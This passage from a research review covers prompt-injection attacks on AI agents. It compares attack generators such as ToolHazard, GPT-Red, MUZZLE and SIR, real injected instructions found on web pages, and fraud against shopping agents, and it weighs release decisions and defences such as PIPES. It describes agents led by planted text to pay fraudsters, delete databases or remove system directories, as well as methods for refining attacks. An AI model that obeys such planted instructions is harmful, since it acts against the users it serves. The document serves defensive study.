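| Model | Extra training | AgentDojo, tasks | AgentDojo, attacks | ToolHazard, tasks | ToolHazard, attacks |
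|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 43.05 | 29.16 | 67.64 | 36.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean only | 46.53 | 27.08 | 73.93 | 19.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | With attacks | 52.08 | 18.34 | 75.94 | 18.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 30.03 | 14.23 | 38.19 | 25.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | Clean only | 40.14 | 13.07 | 68.87 | 32.41 |
| Qwen3-4B | With attacks | 41.73 | 7.17 | 70.68 | 22.76 |

On AgentDojo, training with generated attacks cut attack success from 29.16% to 18.34% for the larger model and from 14.23% to 7.17% for the smaller one. Clean training hardly changed attack success there, so most of the reduction came from the attacks. Both models also completed more of their tasks, but at least for Qwen3-4B, most of that improvement came from clean training, which added about ten points, while the attacks added less than two more.

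On ToolHazard's own test set, clean training alone cut the success rate of attacks against Qwen3-8B from 36.10% to 19.27%, and adding attacks to the training lowered it by only about one more point. For Qwen3-4B, clean training raised attack success to 32.41%. Its task completion also rose, from 38% to 69%, which is consistent with the idea that some attacks had failed earlier because the model was too weak to carry them out. It is unclear why the same training made the larger model safer.

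To test whether the protection extends to new types of attack, Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three of the six types and tested it on the other three. Attack success fell from 37.19% to 26.92%, but it also fell to 28.75% for the copy trained only in clean environments, so training on attacks contributed less than two of the ten points. Mou and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the model learned more than the wording of particular attacks. The AgentDojo result is better evidence that training on generated attacks helps outside ToolHazard, although one of ToolHazard's six attack types also appears in AgentDojo.

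Both of these models are small, but OpenAI has used a related method to train its main models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let an attacking model edit one designated part of each ordinary training task, such as an email or a search result. The attacker, GPT-Red, earned a reward for hijacking a defending model without editing anything else. The defender earned one for resisting and finishing its task, and both models kept learning. In smaller experiments on a simpler kind of attack, defenders became more robust when the attacker learned alongside them than when it stayed the same.

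OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. In scenarios from the public competition, which were not part of GPT-Red's training, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, and none of the attacks people had written for the competition worked. OpenAI also held back the strongest attacks and some types of task from training. On these harder tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with its earlier models, which differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the attacks, whereas the clean copies of Qwen3 do.

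### Searching for attacks in an existing environment

GPT-Red generates new attacks but runs them in OpenAI's existing environments. ToolHazard can generate new environments, such as a hospital or shop, but has only six ways to present the attacker's goal. Mou and colleagues leave the discovery of new types of attack to future work, but two other systems specialise in it.

In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) searched for attacks in The Zoo, a sandbox of working web applications from Mozilla. MUZZLE watches an agent do an ordinary task, chooses a place where an outsider could post text that the agent will read, and revises its attack after each failure. The attack achieved its goal, such as deleting the user's account or obtaining a password, in 44 of 100 runs, and a person confirmed each success. Many of the successful runs had the same goal and targeted the same agent.

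Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another. In two of them, an agent that was supposed to browse classified ads deleted a table from a separate business database. ToolHazard's environments each contain only one application, so they can't reveal this kind of failure.

Agents often started on the attacker's goal without finishing it. With GPT-4o in the most-tested setup, the agent adopted the goal in 43 of 55 runs and completed it in 18. In some of the unfinished runs, it returned to the user's task partway through. The agent's design may matter too. A version that split planning and browsing between two models completed the attacker's goal in 7 of 15 runs, versus 3 of 15 for a version that used one model for both. Syros and colleagues point out that the planner received only a report of whether each step had succeeded, so it couldn't detect that the browsing model was doing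 something else.

Syros and colleagues also report that MUZZLE's attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 20% for a fixed attack from an earlier benchmark. They chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so the 86.7% measures how reliably a known attack works again, not how often MUZZLE finds one. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen3 model, and had no dedicated defences against planted instructions.

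*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 50 cases from RedTeamCUA, an existing benchmark in which an agent reads a web forum and operates a virtual computer. When one of SIR's attacks fails, a model analyzes the agent's actions and adds a general lesson to a shared library, which SIR uses to write later attacks on any of the cases. An attack succeeds only if the agent both carries out the attacker's goal and finishes the user's task. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an attack succeeded.

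| Agent's model | Benchmark's fixed attack | SIR without the lessons | SIR with the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 34 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 28 |

Anyone who tested Gemini 3.5 Flash with only the fixed attack would have concluded that it was safe. But SIR had up to ten attempts at each case, so its success rates are higher than the chance that a single attack works. The rates are also imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8 is about 14% to 37%. Each round of attempts on the Claude models cost $150 to $250, which limited how often Xiong and colleagues could repeat the experiment.

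The lessons remained useful on other tasks. Xiong and colleagues stopped the learning and tried SIR on 50 new cases, with and without the library. The library raised the success rate from 12% to 20% for Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% for Gemini. Two lessons from attacks on Opus 4.6, each tried on its own, also helped against the other two models, though some of these gains were only two or three cases.

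Attack success depends heavily on the agent and the setting. Xiong and colleagues wrote their own version of MUZZLE for RedTeamCUA, and it succeeded in only 6% to 14% of cases. Their version may be weaker than the original, but newer models and a different environment could also explain much of the gap from the original's results. *ANGLER* (2026) tested eight agents on nine websites and found that adapting the attacks raised their success rate only from 15.24% to 20.36%.

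| System | Source of the environment | Source of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ToolHazard | A model writes it | A new goal for each task, presented in one of six fixed ways |
| MUZZLE | Existing web applications | A search that revises failed attacks |
| SIR | An existing benchmark | New text for each case, guided by lessons from failures |
| GPT-Red | OpenAI's existing training tasks | A model trained to attack |

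If the online shop had no test version, its owner would need something like ToolHazard. Once a test version existed, a search like MUZZLE's or SIR's would probably find more of the agent's weaknesses. Although MUZZLE also used a false login page, all four systems mainly plant instructions, so they hardly test how an agent copes with misleading or destabilising environments.

An attack that a model develops in a simulation can also work on a real agent. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it takes requests from customers, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of this agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. It also made the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents.

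## The argument that environment generators are dual-use

OpenAI attacked its own vending machine to find weaknesses before anyone else did, but a thief who wanted cheap goods could have used the same method. A tool is *dual-use* if it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes with little or no change. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, Barrett, Boyd and colleagues (2024) trace the problem back to the synthesis of ammonia, which led to both modern fertilisers and chemical weapons. They expected generative AI to make attacks cheaper and possible for people who previously lacked the skill, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run.

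The claim that environment generators in particular put deployed agents in more danger depends on five premises:

1. Generators make convincing environments cheaply.
2. Turning a test into a trap takes little change.
3. Deployed agents fail in such environments.
4. Attackers can bring deployed agents into contact with what the generators produce.
5. Generators give attackers something they lacked.

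If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

### The price of a hostile shop

Mou and colleagues list the model fees for each stage of ToolHazard, which ran on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. An environment costs about $0.59, a scenario (starting data, a task and its checks) about $0.03, and an attack about $0.05. At these rates, one online shop with five scenarios, each attacked in all six of ToolHazard's ways, would cost about $2.24.

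| Item | Fee for each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | $0.589 | 1 | $0.59 |
| Scenarios | $0.026 | 5 | $0.13 |
| Attacks | $0.053 | 30 | $1.60 |
| Total | | | $2.32 |

Some of this output would be useless. Only 88 of ToolHazard's 191 environments were open to attack, so generating one suitable shop would take 2.2 tries on average and raise the total to about $3. Mou and colleagues also discarded 760 of the 1,800 attacks they generated for training. At that rate, about 17 of the 30 attacks would be usable, at roughly 17 cents each. Running the target agent and anyone's working time would cost extra, but the fees alone wouldn't deter an individual.

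It is harder to show that the environments are convincing. Mou and colleagues report that theirs average 18.25 state attributes and 18.28 tools, compared with 17.35 and 18.5 in the hand-built AgentDojo. But a generated shop can have the right number of tools and still behave quite differently from a real one.

How realistic a generated environment has to be depends on its use. A fake online shop only has to look plausible for the few pages that an agent reads before it pays. But if an attacker wants to practise on a copy of a company's refund system, the copy has to match the original in every detail that the attack relies on. Models aren't good at this. In GlobeBench, the best model correctly predicted the response of real software only about half the time, even with the full history of the interaction. An attacker copying a private system would have less information. There is therefore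 good evidence that models can make plausible fake shops cheaply, but not that they can make accurate copies cheaply.

### Why a trap needs less checking than a test

ToolHazard's attacker only adds text to one field, and the attack costs about a tenth as much as the environment around it.

A trap can also need much less checking than a test. A tester needs a task that meets all five conditions for an informative score, including being solvable and having a correct grader. If a generated task met each condition 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all five $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. A saboteur who just wants the agent to fail can also use many of the remaining tasks, such as one with a refund tool that never works.

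Each ToolHazard environment costs 59 cents, of which 46 cents goes to quality inspection. A saboteur could skip the inspection and pay about 13 cents.

Attackers can also tolerate a high failure rate. If an attack works on a share $q$ of agents, the chance that it works at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $q = 5\%$, the chance that at least one of $n = 60$ independent attempts succeeds is about 95%. A generator whose tasks were sound only 5% of the time would be useless for testing. But attempts on many copies of the same agent aren't independent, so they may nearly all fail or nearly all succeed.

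This asymmetry is smaller for an attacker who wants something specific. A thief needs the agent to read the planted text, act on it, and send the right amount to the right account. The refund tool must also work, so a bug in the shop can prevent the theft. Ideally for the thief, the agent also finishes the user's task, so nobody has a reason to investigate. ToolHazard's attacks have specific goals, and 42% of the training attacks were unusable even though the environments had passed inspection.

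Unlike a tester, a thief doesn't need to write a grader, because the thief can tell whether an attack worked by checking whether the money arrived. But if it didn't, the thief can't tell from that alone what went wrong, and so may not know what to change.

Planting text in an existing environment or making one that obstructs an agent takes little work, but making one that reliably steals takes much of the care that goes into a good test.

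### Failure rates in laboratories and in products

Agents often fail in laboratory tests. ToolHazard's attacks succeeded 27% to 56% of the time on average, depending on the model, and in POTEMKIN, one false passage in ten made 40% of verdicts wrong. But these rates may not apply to current products. POTEMKIN's main results come from 2024 models, and developers have since released successors to all the models in the ToolHazard tests. Neither experiment included the defences that a company might add to its agent, such as filters, spending limits and requests for the user's approval.

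Tests with planted instructions from real web pages give much lower rates. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions, with each page shown in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, did so in only 5 of 800. However, nearly all the planted instructions on the web just tell the model to drop its current task, and an agent that only writes summaries cannot make payments or delete anything. The low rate therefore reflects crude attacks and a harmless task as well as the models' resistance.

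*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two websites that criminals had aimed at agents, both studied by the security firm Zscaler. One posed as the documentation for a Python library and included instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The other imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the official site.

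Zscaler built its own agent and ran it on 26 models, four of which made the fraudulent payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. When the researchers supplied the genuine site for comparison, every model rejected the fake. This affects how to interpret POTEMKIN, because its agents had no independent source to check, whereas agents on the open web can often find one if they look.

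Zscaler's agent wasn't a commercial product either. According to SC Media, it had a cryptocurrency payment tool and was free to choose which tools to use. A company might well give its agent less freedom.

Several teams have attacked real products. *Scamlexity*, a report on AI browsers by the security firm Guardio, describes tests in which agents clicked and paid when faced with a fake Walmart store and a real phishing site that imitated the bank Wells Fargo. The Hacker News (2026) reports two further sets of attacks on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The security firm Trail of Bits extracted private information from services such as Gmail when the user asked for a summary of a web page. Zenity Labs used meeting invitations to steal local files or take over a password manager account, and Perplexity has since fixed the weaknesses that Zenity found. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) recounts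 how four research teams compromised agents, including Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July 2026.

The demonstrations show that deployed agents can fail, but not how often, because these teams were looking for failures and successful attacks are more likely to make the news. Developers will probably not fix every weakness. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI said in December 2025 that such weaknesses in AI browsers are "unlikely to ever" be fully resolved.

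Ordinary safeguards such as spending limits may reduce the damage without preventing it. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the requested payments, between $1 and $5, may be deliberately small to stay within an agent's spending limit. Such a limit protects each user from a large loss, but a fraudster who collected $3 from each of 10,000 agents would still have $30,000.

### Placing traps where agents go

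A generated environment on someone's own computer can't harm anyone else's agent. An attacker has to either put generated content where agents will find it or use the environment privately to prepare an attack.

An attacker can put content in front of an agent without having access to the agent. The criminals behind Zscaler's two cases manipulated search rankings so that agents were more likely to find their sites, and the fake DeBank site had an address similar to the real one. *Phishing for Agents* describes a method from Ang Li and colleagues at Columbia University, who posted links on popular websites that commercial agents tended to trust. The agents could then follow the links to malicious sites. Visa warns of counterfeit shops that would attract shopping agents with very low prices and then steal the stored payment details. This is plausible, since finding low prices is part of the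 agent's job, but Visa gives no count of actual cases.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some smaller collections for planted instructions, and found 15,387 of them on 11,722 pages. In the main collection, about eight pages per million contained one. About 87% of the instructions were hidden from human visitors. The table sorts the instructions by apparent purpose, and some count towards more than one.

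| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

About 80% of the instructions came from the operators of the websites themselves, often to keep AI systems away from their content. Only 1.4% came from user comments and similar contributions. On this evidence, customers rarely plant commands in a shop's comment field. But the search covered mainly public pages, while order comments and support tickets are usually behind a login. Most of the few attempts to extract secrets or run commands targeted customer-support agents, which most closely resemble the shop's refund agent.

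Google searched for planted instructions in a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, and found mainly pranks, experiments and attempts at self-promotion. It saw few attempts to steal data, and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although Google doesn't say how many there were. Many planted instructions predate this rise. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that about two-thirds of the archived copies of its pages from a year earlier already contained an instruction.

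One website in Google's search had a destabilising trap. It directed AI readers to a page that never stops sending text, presumably to waste their resources. Its owner could do this with a single page and didn't need to generate a whole environment.

Attackers can reach agents that browse the public web. Agents that work only inside a company are harder to reach, unless they read something outsiders send in.

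### Practising in private

An attacker can also practise before approaching the real target. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* demonstrates this against the Comet browser, which constantly describes what it sees, plans to do and finds suspicious. Guardio intercepted these descriptions on their way to the browser maker's servers. An automated loop used them to revise a scam page until the browser stopped flagging it as suspicious. Guardio had expected this to take hours, but it took less than four minutes.

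In a demonstration by the security firm Guardio, the Comet browser entered a user's login details on a fake refund page. Every Comet user has the same agent, so a page that works on one copy should work on many. Guardio predicts that criminals will train scams offline "until they work flawlessly on first contact". This forecast is based on one demonstration, and a browser update could stop a particular page from working.

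Guardio could practise on the actual target because anyone can install Comet. An attacker can't install a private shop's refund agent, but an environment generator might help by producing an imitation of the shop for an ordinary agent to work in.

ToolHazard does not model this situation realistically, because it assumes that the attacker and the target agent share tools and interfaces. Its attacker also watches the agent complete normal tasks before choosing where to plant an attack. A customer of the shop, however, would see only the comment field and the agent's replies.

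The assumption about shared interfaces would hold if the shop used a popular open-source package or a public tool server, because an attacker could install the same software. A former employee might also remember how the system worked, or an agent might reveal the names of its tools in conversation. If the shop had built its own system, an outsider would have to guess the field and tool names, and an attack that depended on a wrong one would fail.

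Practising on an imperfect stand-in can still help an attacker. Xiong and colleagues describe how an attacker could learn from an easily accessible agent and apply the lessons to others. Some of SIR's lessons carried over between models, but they tested this within the same benchmark, with the same forum and virtual computer, so the experiment doesn't show whether lessons carry over from an inaccurate copy of the environment. In the vending machine case, GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then succeeded against the real agent, but OpenAI had given it a description of its own system. The danger of practice on a public product has therefore been demonstrated, but it remains mostly a hypothesis that an outsider could practise effectively on their own copy of a private one.

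### Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth

At least one company already openly uses generated pages against automated visitors. Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for websites, sees more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages as training data. Some crawlers ignore a site's request not to collect its pages. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduces a free, optional feature that leads these crawlers into a maze of generated pages.

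When Cloudflare detects such a crawler, it adds hidden links to the page. They lead to AI-generated pages, which link to more such pages. Following them wastes the crawler's time and computing power, and because Cloudflare doesn't block the crawler, its operator has less reason to change tactics. Any visitor that follows four of these links is very likely to be a program, so the links also help Cloudflare identify crawlers it didn't know about.

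Cloudflare generates the pages in advance with an open-source model. The model first lists topics and then writes about each one, which makes the pages more varied. Cloudflare doesn't want to spread misinformation, so the pages contain real scientific facts, though these are unrelated to the website.

AI Labyrinth fits the definition of a destabilising environment, since it diverts the crawler whatever the crawler believes. It is also slightly deceptive, because its pages pass for part of the website. The crawler's operator hasn't agreed to any of this. The case for this hostile environment is still fairly good, because the website's owner has chosen to use it, the crawler has ignored a clear request, the pages state nothing false, and the main harm is some wasted computing.

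The case for the feature is weaker if it catches the wrong visitors. An agent comparing prices for a customer might look like a crawler, and the customer would pay for the wasted steps. Cloudflare says legitimate users and verified crawlers can browse normally, but its announcement gives no error rate. The endless page that Google found is harder to defend on this point because it targets AI readers in general, including assistants that people have sent to read the page for them.

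The Labyrinth is harmless partly because of what Cloudflare chooses to put in it. The same links could lead to false prices or forged product reviews without any change to the software.

AI Labyrinth supports the dual-use argument by showing that a company can generate decoys in bulk and serve them to unwanted visitors. It is much weaker evidence that language-model agents get stuck in them. Many crawlers follow links by fixed rules, whereas an agent can judge that a page is irrelevant and leave. The announcement doesn't measure how much effort the crawlers waste. The pages are also much simpler than a generated shop because they have no tools or changing data.

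### What attackers already have

Criminals can make a fake shop without an environment generator, because the shop needs only some product pages and a payment form, not a large database or a grader. McCarty Carino (2026), in *AI makes it easier to code websites, including ones that scam consumers*, reports that the security firm Netcraft identified 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands.

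A site used to attack agents doesn't always need to be built for them. The Wells Fargo page in Guardio's 2025 tests was an existing phishing site, and the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found was also meant to cheat human developers. If one site can deceive both people and agents, the attacker gains little from a tool that specialises in agents.

Planted instructions are easy to write by hand too. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 54 templates account for 95% of those on the web. Automated searches such as SIR's find better attacks, but SIR learned from failures in an existing benchmark, and Guardio's loop refined its attacks against a real browser. Neither generated an environment with its own database and tools. ToolHazard does, but it presents its attacks in only six fixed ways.

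A generator could help an attacker mainly by providing a copy of a private system to practise on. An attacker who tries 50 versions of an attack on a real shop may lose the account after the third, but can make any number of attempts on a copy without the shop noticing. A generator could also produce copies of many different businesses for about $3 each, while building them by hand would be expensive.

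Measuring this benefit would take a comparison. Two groups could attack the same test shop with the same automated search, while only one of them also practised on a shop generated from public information. The generator's contribution would be

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{with generated copy}) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{without it}).$$

None of the experiments on ToolHazard, SIR or Comet measured this difference. It could be large for shops that run on standard software and close to zero for those with unusual systems.

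Criminals also seem to have had limited interest so far. Proofpoint, a security firm, suggests that they have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works well. Sophos' *AI in the underground* finds that only a limited number of criminals use generative AI in their toolkits, although offers to hire or partner with AI specialists have increased since January 2026. Proofpoint also sees signs on criminal forums that new methods of indirect prompt injection are coming. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks.

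Attackers' apparent low interest in environment generators is only weak evidence that the generators are useless to them. Interest may grow as more agents handle money, and a search of public web pages wouldn't detect someone practising in private.

The premises about cost and ease of conversion are therefore well supported for fake websites, planted text and sabotage. There is also good evidence that some deployed agents fail and that attackers can reach those that browse the web, but not that deployed agents fail as often as agents in laboratory tests. The premise that generators give attackers something they lacked is the weakest, because it rests largely on untested copies of private systems. For now, there is more reason to worry about software that searches for attacks automatically than about software that only generates environments.

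## Release decisions and protection of deployed agents

Researchers who build an environment generator must decide whether to publish its code, prompts and data. Publishing them lets others check the work and test their own agents, but may also help attackers. A company that uses agents has no say in this decision, so it needs protections that work even against someone who has the generator.

### Misuse statements and published materials

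Many AI papers include a statement about ethics or wider impact, and the table below compares six of these statements. Five concern systems that appear earlier in this report. The sixth is from *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which generates command-line training tasks and adjusts each one to the ability of the agent being trained.

| System | Risks in the statement | Are hostile environments among them? | Code | Prompts | Environments or data |
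|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | Generated worlds may not match real ones | No | Linked | Some printed | Released |
| Envs-FORGE | More capable and persistent agents | No | Linked | Main parts printed | No separate link in the main text |
| Verified websites | Spam, credential abuse and phishing by trained agents | No | No link in the main text | None in the main text | No link in the main text |
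| ToolHazard | Harmful content in the dataset | Only as content to restrict | Linked | Printed for every stage | Restricted, according to the ethics statement |
| SIR | Attackers could reuse the method and its lessons | Yes, as planted instructions | Project page linked | Example printed | Lessons and sample attacks printed |
| EnvTrap | No statement in the main text | No | Linked | Hand-written rules choose the layouts | Linked |

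The statements for the three ordinary generators concern the agents that people train with them. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang and colleagues worry about the harm a trained agent might do to websites, but not about the harm a generated website might do to an agent. They mention as safeguards that their sites run in a sandbox and contain invented data. These protect real users during training, but the sandbox would not help if someone put one of the sites on the public web. After repairs, the sites also work well for human visitors, who completed 91.4% of tasks, up from 36.9% before.

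Wang and colleagues come closest to discussing the subject in their limitations section, where they call for agents trained in Agent World Model to be tested against deliberate attacks before anyone uses them in production. They do not consider that their generator could help to produce such attacks.

These omissions are understandable, since there is little evidence that ordinary generators help attackers much. But Envs-FORGE shows how small the change from training to sabotage can be. It predicts how often the agent would pass each possible rewrite of a task, then favours rewrites with a predicted pass rate $p$ near a target $\tau$:

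$$F = \exp\left(-\frac{(p - \tau)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \tau = 0.5,\ \sigma = 0.2.$$

Suppose an agent passes a task half the time. A variation of equal difficulty has $p = 0.5$ and scores 1, while a harder version has $p = 0.25$ and scores 0.46, so Envs-FORGE selects the variation. With $\tau = 0$, the variation would score only 0.04, and Envs-FORGE would select the harder version. Changing $\tau$ would therefore make Envs-FORGE favor tasks the agent is likely to fail over tasks that are useful for training. These tasks would still be solvable, because Envs-FORGE discards any task whose reference solution fails. A saboteur would also still have to present them to a deployed agent.

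Xiong and colleagues are the most candid of the six groups about the risk of misuse. They acknowledge that SIR could make attacks easier to develop and that publishing its lessons may help adversaries. They still publish some of the lessons for defensive research, and ask readers to test only with permission and to report weaknesses to the affected developers.

### ToolHazard's restricted dataset

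In their ethics statement, Mou and colleagues restrict the ToolHazard dataset to authorised researchers because it contains harmful content, but they don't explain there how a researcher becomes authorised. Yet in the same paper they link to the code on GitHub, print the prompts for every stage, and describe "all core resources" as publicly available in a second, anonymised repository.

These statements are compatible if the repositories contain the software but not the finished attacks. However, Mou and colleagues also promise everything needed to replicate their experiments, and repeating the tests exactly would require the same 87 tasks and their attacks. It is unclear from the paper which of these an outsider can get.

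The restriction would do little to stop an attacker in either case. At ToolHazard's reported prices, generating 140 environments, 300 scenarios and 1,800 attacks, the numbers behind its training set, would cost about $186:

$$140 \times \$0.589 + 300 \times \$0.026 + 1{,}800 \times \$0.053 \approx \$186.$$

Someone with the code and prompts could therefore produce a similar dataset for less than a single commercial task often costs. Restricting the test set makes more sense as a way to keep it out of models' training data, but Mou and colleagues give a different reason.

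### Four ways to release an attack generator

| Option | Gain to defenders | Obstacle to attackers | How easily could a capable model rebuild what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Anyone can test or train an agent | None | Nothing is missing |
| Withhold the attack module | Anyone can generate ordinary test worlds, but must write the attacks | Small if the paper explains the module | Probably easily for ToolHazard |
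| Give access to vetted users | Approved teams get everything; small firms may get nothing | Lasts until someone leaks or rebuilds it | Easily, if the prompts are public |
| Delay publication | Affected developers can prepare first; others wait | Strong at first, then weaker | Attackers may find the same weaknesses during the delay |

Publishing everything helps defenders most. A small company could test its own agent, and model developers could train on the generated attacks. Such training made Qwen3 models harder to hijack.

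Withholding ToolHazard's attack module would deprive defenders of an analysis they need. The module identifies fields that can hold free text, finds which tools write to and read from each one, and keeps the fields that have both a writer and a reader. An attacker can use this list to choose a target, but the shop's owner could use it to find every place where a customer's words reach the agent. A capable coding model could probably rebuild the analysis from the published description, although none of the six papers tests how long that would take.

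SIR gives a rough measure of what attackers gain from published lessons. On new cases, with one attempt at each, the library of lessons raised the success rate by 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the agent's model. Withholding the library would deny attackers these gains until they rebuilt it. Rebuilding it through ten rounds of learning on a Claude model, at up to $250 a round, would cost at most about $2,500. That cost might deter a prankster, but not an organised criminal group.

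Counting failed attempts wouldn't be a reliable defence either. When SIR succeeded, it needed an average of only 1.2 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.2 against Opus 4.8.

Delaying publication may help more, because models change quickly. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Opus 4.8 in May, and SIR succeeded less than half as often against the newer model. But lessons learned against the older model still helped against the newer one, so a three-month delay would have made them less useful without making them harmless. Xiong and colleagues don't report that Anthropic saw their attacks between the two releases, so the newer model's better resistance can't be credited to early disclosure.

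The best choice therefore depends on what the release contains. There is a good case for publishing ordinary generators and tools that find exposed fields, because they help defenders and others could easily rebuild them. The case for delay is stronger when the release includes attacks that work on a current product and its developer can still fix the weakness. Vetted access is hard to justify for a dataset that outsiders can regenerate from public prompts.

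### Legal rules and security guidance

The law on attack tools depends largely on their purpose. Under the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, member countries agree to criminalise the distribution of software designed mainly for computer crime when the distributor intends that use. The convention exempts authorised security testing. A research release with a genuine defensive purpose would probably not be a crime under this rule, even if a criminal later used the software.

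Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, take effect later and require these systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their behaviour. A shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Neither requirement specifically covers publishing an attack generator.

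OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It recommends granting minimal permissions, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, clearly marking outside content and running simulated attacks. This advice fits the shop's agent better than the AI Act does, but it is voluntary.

### PIPES: checking who can vouch for a claim

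OWASP's advice to mark outside content doesn't specify how an agent should use the marks. If the shop's agent ignored everything written by outsiders, it couldn't read a complaint about a broken blender. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) proposes letting outside content inform the agent only about matters the content's author can vouch for.

In one example, a user asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker's restaurant has a rating of 3.9 and an honest rival has 4.5. Restaurants write their own tags, which normally describe the food, but the attacker uses them to claim that the platform has raised the restaurant's rating to 4.9. The agent treats this claim as true and orders from the attacker. A safety check on the agent's actions approves the order, because choosing the highest-rated restaurant is what the user asked for.

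PIPES checks each tool response before the agent reads it, using two questions:

- Is this the kind of information that this part of the response should contain? Tags should describe food, not announce ratings.
- Does it contradict or override a more trusted source? A restaurant can't overrule the platform's own rating.

A model answers both questions for every piece of free text in the response. Ordinary code handles numbers and other values with a fixed format, which PIPES then treats as trusted facts for comparison. PIPES flags text that fails either check. In the shop, a customer could write in a comment that the blender arrived broken, but the comment couldn't change the refund policy.

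For a product record, the tool's developer can write down in advance who controls each field and what belongs there. An email could be about almost anything, so PIPES also uses the agent's reason for opening it. If the agent is looking for a login code from GitHub, a supposed GitHub code from another sender is suspicious. The company that runs the agent decides whether to remove flagged text, add a warning, block the response or ask a person.

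Kariyappa and colleagues tested the version of PIPES that removes flagged text on 195 attack cases from two benchmarks. The attacker controlled one part of a tool response and could rewrite it after each failure. The attacker also saw the reasoning of both the agent and the defence, which is more than most real attackers would see. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent, PIPES cut average attack success from 84.7% to 2.3%. The agent completed 92.5% of normal tasks with PIPES and 90.6% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

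This is strong evidence that PIPES stops outsiders from making claims they have no authority to make. It would do less against an outsider who lies about something within their authority. If the shop relies on a courier's delivery records, PIPES would accept a forged record from the courier's account as legitimate. A seller could also get a false price past PIPES by entering it in the price field, because PIPES treats numbers as trusted. It probably wouldn't flag a loop of policy pages either, since the pages are accurate.

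PIPES also depends on good descriptions of each tool. Kariyappa and colleagues wrote the missing ones from documentation and typical data, and they expect tool developers to publish such descriptions. An incorrect description could make PIPES remove honest complaints or let false claims through.

Mou and colleagues found that attacks worked better when the agent encountered the planted text early in its task and when that text was in the last field of a tool's response. They tested this with only one of their six types of attack. The shop could easily move customer comments away from the end of each order record, but the experiment doesn't show how much this would help once attackers adapted.

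### Permissions and confirmation

Limited permissions reduce the damage even if the attack fools the agent. The shop could build its refund tool to refund only the original card, no more than the price paid, and only once per order. A planted instruction to pay a different card would then fail. A forged delivery record could still produce an improper refund, but the loss would be at most the price of one order. However, a person would have to handle legitimate refunds that break these rules, such as one for a customer whose card has expired.

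Limiting the agent's permissions would also have reduced the damage in some of SIR's attacks. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 used administrator rights to encrypt and remove a system directory while it was supposed to be installing a browser extension. An agent without those rights couldn't have done this, although it could still have deleted the user's own files.

The websites in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* have a similar limit, though not as a defence against attackers. Each event, such as placing an order, may change only certain fields, and software checks the change before saving it. When Zhang and colleagues removed that check, the share of updates that broke a site's rules rose from 2.8% to 14.3%. A language model proposed these updates, so the result shows that such limits catch a model's ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show how well they would withstand an attack.

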